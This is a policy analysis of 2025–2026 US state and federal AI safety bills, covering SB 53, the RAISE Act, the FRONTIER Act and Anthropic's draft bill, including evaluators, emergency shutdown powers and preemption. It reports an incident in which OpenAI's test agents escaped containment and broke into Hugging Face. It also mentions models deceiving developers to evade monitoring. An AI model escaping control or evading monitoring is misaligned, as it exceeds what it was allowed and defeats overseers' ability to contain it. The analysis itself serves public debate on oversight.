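The incident reports and summaries of internal risks that developers send to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymous annual totals. The Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether the definitions still cover the right companies.

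### What the legislature cut, and who had asked

The Assembly amended the bill on 2 September and again on 5 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Bauer-Kahan's committee reviewed it again on 11 September. In a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the committee's staff listed more than a dozen ways the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the most important changes with the requests that the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had made in July.

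| | After the July hearing | Final text | What the trade groups had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Nothing, as they wrote before the committee added audits |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million for the main duties | Rules based on a model's risk instead of the developer's size |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | No such power for the Attorney General |
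| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | 60 days to correct a violation |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries for the state | Less specific disclosure |
| Stolen model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | A narrower definition of incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors working on catastrophic risk | Employees working on critical safety risks | No contractors in the definition of employee |
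| False statements | Banned if materially misleading | Exemption for reasonable statements in good faith | A requirement of intent |

The trade groups clearly got much of what they wanted. Their letter doesn't show who persuaded Wiener in private, or who wanted the audits removed. A Politico Pro report, to which KQED (2025) linked, referred to "apparent input from OpenAI, others". This is a lead, but it doesn't establish which company asked for which change.

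The weaker incident rules may be the most serious loss. If someone steals the weights of a model that can help design a virus, the state needs to know that day, because any deaths will come later. Under the final text, the theft alone is not a critical safety incident. Loss of control also counts only if it kills or injures someone. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might therefore not count.

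The new penalties are harder to judge. In July the committee proposed a scale of penalties from $10,000 for a harmless and unknowing violation to $10 million for repeatedly and knowingly endangering people. The final law instead caps penalties at $1 million per violation and bases the amount on severity. Compared with the July proposal, the maximum is a tenth as high for the worst repeat offenders but could in theory be a hundred times as high for a harmless, unknowing violation. The trade groups complained about this and about losing the 30 days that the July text had allowed for correcting a minor first violation.

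Some of their other complaints were reasonable too. They compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting its camera locations online, and the July text did require "specific detail" about cybersecurity. They also pointed out that the working group had warned against thresholds based on developer size, since a small company can build a risky model. The legislature raised the revenue threshold anyway. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, mistakenly attacked SB 53 for a $100 million threshold on computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in this bill.

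### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, in the final week of the legislative session and three days after the last amendments. Fortune (2025) reported that no other major AI laboratory backed the bill. KQED wrote that the endorsement might help convince Newsom.

Anthropic again argued mainly that a law would stop competition from weakening voluntary practices. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had managed to do its safety testing while growing fast, so other large companies could too.

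Anthropic also claimed that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, unlike the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. This was generous to SB 53, because the legislature had just removed the audits that were the bill's most direct means of verification. It was also unfair to SB 1047, which had let developers choose their own tests.

Wiener was delighted by Anthropic's support for SB 53. He said that it can be hard to tell where AI companies will stand on safety, then added, "Never Anthropic." The committee's list of supporters includes Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project, several unions and the Center for AI Policy, which wanted a licensing system for frontier models. The listed opponents are business and technology groups. Advocates who wanted much stricter rules evidently saw SB 53 as a worthwhile start.

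Amodei continued to defend the law against the charge that it would hurt startups. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports him as saying that a profit threshold protects them. The threshold is actually based on revenue. A profit threshold would exempt even a giant laboratory if it spent more than it earned.

### Whether Anthropic wanted a stronger bill

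In October 2026 Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, who had published a list of Anthropic's actions that worried him. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, Amodei put SB 53 first among the things Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage. He wrote that the company had "argued for a stronger version of SB53 than was ultimately passed" and was "not the limiting factor" in how strong the bill became. Calvin's employer, Encode, had sponsored the bill, so Calvin was well placed to contradict him.

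Anthropic's statements at the time give this some support. Its endorsement named three areas where the rules should go further. Anthropic worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules. The last two resemble provisions the legislature had just removed. The July text had required detailed testing procedures and had let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer. Amodei also told KQED that week that the bill could go further, a year before he took the same position in the later argument.

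The public evidence does not show that Anthropic supported audits, the most important provision the bill lost. Anthropic did not list them among the three changes it said it wanted, and its own transparency proposal of July 2025 did not include them. It was also not a registered supporter of the bill's July version, which was stronger than the one it endorsed. That absence is only limited evidence, since the disclosure duties were only a week old at the time and Anthropic did not register as an opponent either.

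The September amendments match the trade groups' requests, which suggests that Amodei is broadly right about the limiting factor. Other companies and their associations wanted a weaker bill than Anthropic did. A letter or draft amendment from that summer would show whether Anthropic tried in private to save the audits. Until someone publishes one, the fair reading is that Anthropic wanted somewhat more disclosure and more adaptable rules, and accepted the loss of outside verification without public complaint.

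### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. They would have had to write and follow a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and could not have released a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

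Two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked Hochul to veto the bill. The Chamber of Progress called it an eviction notice for New York's AI startups, though probably few of them had spent $100 million on training. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, claimed that people from Andreessen Horowitz were phoning New York's members of Congress to get them to speak against it. Bores is the only source for that claim. Transformer also relayed an unattributed report that a group backed by the firm planned to spend more than six figures fighting this and other AI bills in the state.

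While the bill was waiting for Hochul's decision, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a list of concerns about it, though he did not call for a veto. He thought some key definitions were too broad for developers to know how to comply with them. He complained that a company might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state took action. He thought the 72-hour reporting deadline was too short and would lead to needless reports that distracted from real problems. He also warned that fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations were a real risk to smaller companies.

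Bores replied that parts of this were misleading or inflammatory, and that Anthropic's usual urgency about public safety seemed to be missing. He was right about small companies, because the bill covered only developers with at least $100 million to spend on computing, and courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Clark could have made a better case by citing a startup that raises a large sum and spends it on training before it has customers. California's revenue threshold protects such a company, but New York's bill did not.

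The arguments about reporting were more evenly balanced. Bores said that financial firms already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and that the first report could be short. This answers the complaint about the deadline fairly well, but not the complaint that the definition of an incident was too broad, since even a short report on something trivial wastes time. Anthropic had at least been consistent, as it had also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours in its letter on SB 1047.

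Anthropic was less consistent about whether companies should get a chance to correct mistakes. Bores thought that giving them this right would leave the law "effectively toothless". The following month, Anthropic included a 30-day correction period in its own proposal. In September it endorsed SB 53, which has none, so the right to correct mistakes can't have been a condition of its support.

The biggest difference between the RAISE Act and Anthropic's proposal was the Act's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The ban would have let the state act against a developer that had published an honest plan, followed it and still released a model that was too dangerous. None of Clark's four complaints was about the ban, but he did say that state bills should be "narrowly focused on transparency", which would rule out a ban of this kind, and that ideally the whole country would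 have a single rule.

Some people in the safety movement were furious. One wrote that Anthropic was misrepresenting the bill and that anyone working on AI capabilities there should stop. Anthropic had criticised the bill without formally opposing it or asking for a veto. But groups urging Hochul to veto it could now point out that even the laboratory best known for worrying about catastrophe had doubts.

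Hochul had plenty of time to hear them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* explained that the bill would not become law until legislators delivered it to her, and that they could choose when to do so. She signed it in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The negotiated version follows SB 53 closely. It drops the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, raises the main threshold to $500 million of revenue, and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

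New York's law is still stricter than California's in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and California has no equivalent. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

Anthropic welcomed the result. Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs, told The New York Times that the laws in two of the largest states should inspire Congress to build on them. The company got most of what Clark had asked for, but not the longer deadline. It is hard to say how much his criticism contributed, because Hochul was under pressure from much larger opponents and already had a California law to copy.

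### Illinois and the return of audits

In 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Encode campaigned for the law after California had dropped audits from Encode's own bill there.

Anthropic called for compulsory evaluation in June 2026, and OpenAI called for stricter Californian rules that August. Both companies thus agreed with the advocates in general that outsiders should check a developer's work, though a letter on the Illinois bill itself would be stronger evidence of their positions on it. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had played a key role in "other state laws" besides SB 53, but he didn't name them.

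An annual audit can show whether a company keeps its promises, but it is less suited to stopping a particular release. Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months and the auditor comes each January. If the developer skips a promised test in February, nobody outside the company will examine this for eleven months, and by then three more models will be on the market. The company may still run the test because it could be found out later, but an advocate who fears a single release could be catastrophic will want someone to examine the model before it is released.

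Auditors also need a reason to be honest with the company that pays them. California's abandoned clause would have set a fine of up to $10,000 for an auditor's violation, very little compared with the fees that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could offer. A state that relies on audits has to decide who qualifies as an auditor and how to penalize misconduct.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

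California took up that problem in two bills of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both date from 2025 and are mainly about the people who check AI systems. Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added the audits to SB 53, wrote AB 1405. It began as a plan to have AI auditors enrol with the state and to let the public report misconduct.

The first version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Safety advocates had good reason to be wary of that defence. If certifiers compete for customers, developers will be drawn to the least demanding one, and a certificate that also protects them in court gives them less reason to do more than it requires. The defence also conflicts with Anthropic's own 2024 argument for liability.

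Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the two bills, which fits with their calls for outside evaluation. They also have a practical interest, because once Illinois requires audits, developers need to know which auditors are competent and would much prefer one recognised standard to a different one in each state. Advocates who want reliable audits need competent auditors just as much, so AB 1405 was easy for the two sides to agree on. SB 813 was bound to be harder, because the advocates' view of private certification depends on who approves the certifiers and what a developer gets in return.

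### Where the two sides agreed

| Law | What its backers first wanted | What came of it | Anthropic's position | Common ground with the advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Published safety plans that developers must follow; the committee added audits | Published plans, confidential incident reports and fines of up to $1 million, without audits | Endorsed it on 8 September 2025 and asked for more detail and adaptable rules | Nearly the whole final law |
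| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | The same, plus a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks and fines of up to $30 million | A law close to SB 53, with 72-hour reporting and a state office | Criticised the first text in June 2025 and welcomed the final one | Disclosure, but not the release ban or the 72-hour deadline |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Annual independent audits | The first state law to require them | Had called for compulsory independent evaluation by June 2026 | The principle that outsiders should check developers |
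| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Private certification, and a state register of auditors | Bills on who may check AI developers | Backed both, as did OpenAI | The need for competent auditors |

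## Who may stop a dangerous model: the federal proposals of 2026

None of the new state laws banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. In 2026 the debate over stopping a model moved to Washington, where three documents addressed it. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June, two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and on 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The main difference between the two bills is that FRONTIER would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model immediately and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first.

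### Anthropic's framework of June

Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The framework that Anthropic published with his essay covers four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research. A developer would have to test its models for each and publish an assessment of its overall risk at least every six months. It would also have to protect its models against theft, including by its own staff, and regularly try to break through its own defences. Fines would rise with repeated violations and worldwide revenue.

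Each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, work with the developer's most capable models and question the developer about them. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk. The developer could keep trade secrets out of this review but would otherwise have little control over it.

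Anthropic recognised that companies might seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, that the industry pay them through a common fund, and that legislators look into licensing. These were mostly options for legislators to consider rather than firm recommendations.

Anthropic also listed options for giving an agency the power to stop a model. The agency might act if a developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if a risk assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, forbid it to release new models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already on the market. To prevent abuse, legislators could limit the agency to these grounds rather than let it act on its own opinion of the danger. They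 could also make it go to court for each remedy, perhaps allowing it to impose provisional measures in an emergency that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

Under this plan, if an evaluator found a significant risk, the agency would have grounds to act whether or not a disaster was close. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the rules would apply to Anthropic itself, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

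### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They had spent seven weeks reworking part of an earlier discussion draft, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases. In the same release, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", although he saw flaws in it.

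The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill with three tiers of requirements. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer that also had more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit of its compliance. A developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending would need a licensed evaluator to assess it continuously. Roughly five companies would be in that top tier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

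A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the evaluators. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. A licensed evaluator would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the evaluator would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was good enough. An evaluator could lose its licence if it passed a model that turned out to lack adequate safeguards.

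The threat of losing a licence matters a lot because the bill would protect evaluators from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence that the evaluator's wilful misconduct had caused it.

Evaluators would have to judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is permissive for the worst disasters. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes, although few people would knowingly accept a 1% chance of a disaster that large. The developer would also collect many of the benefits while other people bore most of the risk.

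FRONTIER would give the government much more room to set standards than Anthropic had wanted in 2024. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would then review them every year. A developer that ignored the requirements could be fined up to $1 million a day. For the smallest company in the top tier, with $5 billion of revenue over three years, that is a little more than a fifth of its daily revenue.

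Under FRONTIER, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that determine who is covered but could not lower them, so if researchers learned to train dangerous models more cheaply, only Congress could extend the law to those models. Anthropic's framework is better on this point because it starts at a tenth of FRONTIER's computing threshold and has an agency review the criteria every year. It would also put evaluators to work sooner. FRONTIER allows six months for the licensing rules and then a year from the first licence, so developers might not need an evaluator for about eighteen months.

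Under the emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if there was no time.

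The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within another thirty. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model offline longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on the basis of new findings. Anyone who broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for doing so wilfully.

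No court could review an order until it became final, except on constitutional questions. Once an order was final, a federal court in Washington could overturn it if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge asks whether the Secretary acted reasonably, not whether the judge would have made the same decision.

FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk is much the same as the one in California's SB 53, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that may be far off, which would make the emergency power broader than its name suggests, though a court might well read it more narrowly.

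### How the leaked draft would work

Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the draft and told Reuters that it represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported. All of this resembles FRONTIER. The procedure for stopping a model does not:

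1. An independent evaluator periodically assesses the developer and its models. Evaluators register with Commerce, and developers may pay them as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. The evaluator finds an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
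3. The evaluator reports this to Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
4. If Commerce agrees that the model should stop, it petitions the federal district court in Washington.
5. A judge decides whether to suspend the model.

The evaluator's report starts this process but carries little weight when the judge decides. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case for why the model was dangerous, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how much a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose comments Mowshowitz reprinted, said Commerce would also have to show why no alternative to a suspension would prevent the catastrophe.

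Suppose the government's biologists think a model could help an amateur produce a pandemic virus, and the developer's biologists think it could not. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could take the model offline while they argued, and would win in court if it was reasonable to believe the government's experts. Under the draft, people could keep using the model until a judge, probably with no training in biology, decided the government's experts were right. If the judge was unsure, the developer would probably win.

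Calvin objected that the judge would have to consider the harm from suspending a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. Suppose that a suspension would cost the developer and its users $5 billion, and that the model has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, so a judge who weighed both sides would suspend the model, while one who considered only the $5 billion might not. The judge would almost certainly consider the catastrophe anyway, having just decided whether it was imminent. But the developer's lawyers could cite the omission, which would have been easy to avoid.

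The 72-hour deadline runs from the end of the assessment, so an evaluator who noticed the danger halfway through could apparently finish the remaining work before reporting it. FRONTIER also sets a 72-hour deadline, but it starts when the evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the evaluator has to report sooner if it can.

The draft would stop every other federal agency or officer from suspending a model, and most news reports mentioned this. FRONTIER has a similar clause that names the President, but it covers only restrictions that rest substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. The two bills also share their thresholds for deaths and damage, so the complaint that 50 deaths is too high a threshold applies to both. But the draft lists fewer dangers and seems to leave out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which FRONTIER covers.

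| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | At least one, with no financial interest in the developer; licensing is an option | Licensed by Commerce for the largest developers | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Rules an agency can write | Possible updates to coverage and guidance | Minimum standards for safety frameworks and evaluators | Almost none |
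| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court at its request | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders | A court, at Commerce's request |
| Internal use | Covered in risk reports, but with no clear power to stop it | The Secretary can stop it | A court can stop it |

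### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. The attack did not come close to killing 50 people. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored FRONTIER, evidently had this incident in mind when she said in a statement released by Rep. Trahan's office that such events "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

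None of the three texts was law at the time, but their terms show roughly what each would have required. FRONTIER counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the attack once it had good reason to believe that its agents were responsible. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill.

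The Under Secretary could then have ordered an extra assessment of OpenAI. If OpenAI's evaluator had earlier found the company's safeguards acceptable and then changed its mind, it would have had seven days to tell the government. The Secretary might also have issued an emergency order, though this is less certain. Because the attack was over, the Secretary would have had to argue that the same agents might do something far worse if OpenAI kept using them. An order could have been narrow, such as a ban on further hacking tests until OpenAI had fixed its containment.

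Under Anthropic's June framework, very little would have happened. A loss of control was a reportable incident only if it caused death or bodily injury. OpenAI might have had to report the attack if the agents had deceived it to get around its monitoring, but it would have had 15 days to do so. The remedies for dangerous models mainly covered models that a company had deployed or wanted to deploy, not ones it was still testing.

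The October draft is better than the framework on this point. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that developers would have to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems, and that a court could halt internal use. Mowshowitz, who reprinted Cimino's statement, complained that the attack "would not trigger anything" without 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. That is probably too harsh, since by Cimino's account OpenAI would have had to report the attack. Hashim, who dislikes the bill, also credits it with provisions on containment failure.

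Mowshowitz has a much stronger case on stopping the model. Commerce would have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent even though the attack was over and OpenAI had moved to contain the agents. A judge who owed the department no deference could easily have found no emergency. The draft would thus have informed the government of the attack, a serious warning, but given it little power to respond.

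### The reaction to the draft

Safety advocates reacted angrily to the leak. Calvin was "viscerally angry" and thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had written about the role of liability in AI governance, called it "astonishingly bad". Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote that the bill would make it even harder for a court to block an AI that threatened all humanity.

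The comparison with existing law depends partly on the states. Eight of them were already asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, and Hashim reports that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin's claim is therefore plausible, because a dangerous model may become harder to stop overall if Congress blocks state action and makes the new federal power difficult to use.

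Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, thought the bill closely matched Anthropic's June framework, and asked how the company could watch the events of the summer and still consider its June proposals sufficient. Mowshowitz thought the bill was weaker than the framework, and the texts mostly support him. In June Anthropic had suggested letting an agency act on a finding of significant risk, without having to show that disaster was imminent, or simply because a developer had not published its reports. Going to court was also one of the June options, so Anthropic had not reversed itself on that. It had chosen some of the more cautious options and added an imminence requirement.

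Hashim was also troubled by how rigid the bill was. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that AI is improving very quickly. It also departs from the company's argument against SB 1047 that legislators shouldn't fix rules in place before anyone knew what worked. One way to address that problem is to let an agency revise the rules, as FRONTIER does.

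Bullock gave the draft a more mixed review. He called it "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier laboratories had. But he found it weaker than FRONTIER, mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdown, and thought new bills should go further than FRONTIER now that politicians were taking safety more seriously. He later called it "kind of wild" not to license evaluators, because they would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

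Reputation might restrain some evaluators, and a developer that wanted an honest opinion could pay for a good one, but the law is needed for developers that don't want one. Anthropic had described the same danger in its June framework, so self-certification is hard to defend as an accident.

Even so, Bullock and Hashim both found provisions that improve on FRONTIER:

- Bullock liked the requirement to engage evaluators on a continuing basis, though FRONTIER's largest developers would also face continuous assessment.
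- He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information, but thought they might conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government.
- Hashim praised the rules on developers' security.
- He also welcomed the draft's treatment of containment failures and of risks from automated AI research.

The addition of automated research is important because an AI system that speeds up the development of its successors could leave evaluators with much less time to assess each one. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention automated research.

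### Anthropic's reply and the fear of abuse

Cimino described the draft, which Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, as a translation of the June framework into legislative language. He said it did not include everything the company ultimately wanted in law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. But he agreed that the standard could not be so high that the government never used the power when needed. He said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers.

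Mowshowitz answered that workplace law is a poor template for handling mistakes that nobody can undo, and that even under that law, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He thought the government should take a dangerous AI model down first and argue about it later. He also said that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

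Anthropic has unusual reasons to worry about abuse of government power. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon, and by June it was in court fighting the Pentagon's decision to list it as a supply chain risk. On 12 June, two days after Axios reported on the framework, export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its most advanced models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

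Anthropic therefore proposed its options for blocking powers before the government suspended its models, and the company circulated the stricter draft afterwards. This timing is consistent with the suspension having made Anthropic more wary, but does not prove it, because the conflict with the Pentagon had begun earlier and the June framework already contained safeguards against overreach. Cimino's passage on blocking did not mention the suspension or the Pentagon conflict.

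Others inferred from the draft's text and timing that Anthropic's fear of the government had shaped it. Hashim wrote that the draft was clearly the work of a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop it. Mowshowitz thought the company was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. Bullock was more sympathetic. He noted that someone who takes safety seriously might also want to limit rulemaking and emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly, because those are the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse.

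Anthropic does have reason to fear FRONTIER, which would let a Secretary keep a model offline for up to 45 days before any court considered whether the decision was reasonable. That is more than twice as long as the suspension in June. Because Anthropic's revenue depends on a few models, 45 days could do lasting damage, and the threat of an order might be enough to make the company give way in an unrelated dispute. The written findings, the reports to Congress and the expedited hearing would all help, but a Secretary who serves at the President's pleasure would control the first two.

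The draft probably would not have protected Anthropic from the June suspension, however. Cimino said that it would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls, and the government used export controls in June. FRONTIER's exclusivity clause might not have helped either, unless the government's reason for the suspension was an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz saw the episode as a reason to support a formal power. He argued that since the government can already take a model offline in an improvised way, a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court would be an improvement.

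One option in the June framework might reconcile both sides' concerns. It is an emergency measure that takes effect at once but expires after a set period unless a court upholds it. The government could then stop a dangerous model the same day, and a company could expect a judge to hear its side within, say, a week or two. FRONTIER allows an immediate order but doesn't provide for an early court hearing, while the draft requires the government to go to court first.

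### What followed the leak

Anthropic promised changes within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* that Cimino conceded the clause overriding state laws was not precise enough, and that Anthropic said it would rewrite it. Cimino promised less on the other points. The company was looking into stricter incident reporting and ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, and planned to publish proposals on evaluators soon. He also said it was time to reconsider the thresholds for deaths and damage, and that Anthropic would explore in the coming months how the government might adjust the pace of the whole industry. He committed only to continuing the dialogue about the standard Commerce would have to meet in court, not to lowering it.

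Trahan meanwhile began to rewrite FRONTIER. Her office released a summary of the new version on 19 November, but ten days later had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would let stricter state laws survive and require developers to report more kinds of safety incident. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

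Automated research was one of the few subjects on which critics had preferred Anthropic's draft to the original FRONTIER, so the two sides had moved closer on it by early December. They were still far apart on emergency powers.

In September, sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that a rival Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan could probably pass her version in the new House without Obernolte, but it would still need at least four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and then President Trump's signature.

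## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Most federal AI proposals since 2025 would have preempted at least some state law. Anthropic publicly opposed the broadest of them, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In June 2026 it set a demanding condition for accepting narrower preemption, which its own leaked draft bill did not clearly meet. Trahan's rewrite of FRONTIER would instead let stricter state laws stand.

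### What each kind of preemption does to a stricter state rule

If a company can't obey both a state law and a federal law, the federal law overrides the state law, even if Congress never mentioned the states. Congress can also override state laws that a company could obey along with federal law, and bills differ in how many of those laws they override.

In September 2026 the Massachusetts senate was considering a requirement that AI developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. If Massachusetts adopted this rule and Congress required one evaluation a year, a developer could obey both laws by commissioning three evaluations a year. Whether federal law preempted the state rule would therefore depend on the wording of the federal law.

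| Kind of preemption | What Congress displaces | Massachusetts's evaluations | A state law protecting children from chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All state regulation of AI | Void; the developer needs one evaluation a year | Void |
| Subject-limited | State rules on listed subjects, such as evaluation | Void; the developer needs one evaluation a year | Survives, if child protection is not on the list |
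| Floor | State rules weaker than the federal one | Survive; the developer needs three evaluations a year | Survives, unless a federal rule on the same subject is stricter |

A moratorium resembles full preemption, except that Congress doesn't have to replace the state rules. Under a moratorium with no federal rules, the developer would not have to run any evaluations.

Bills that preempt state law only on certain subjects usually include savings clauses, which list the kinds of state law that Congress means to leave alone. Courts then have to decide whether a particular state law falls under the preempted subjects or the savings clause.

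### The moratorium of 2025

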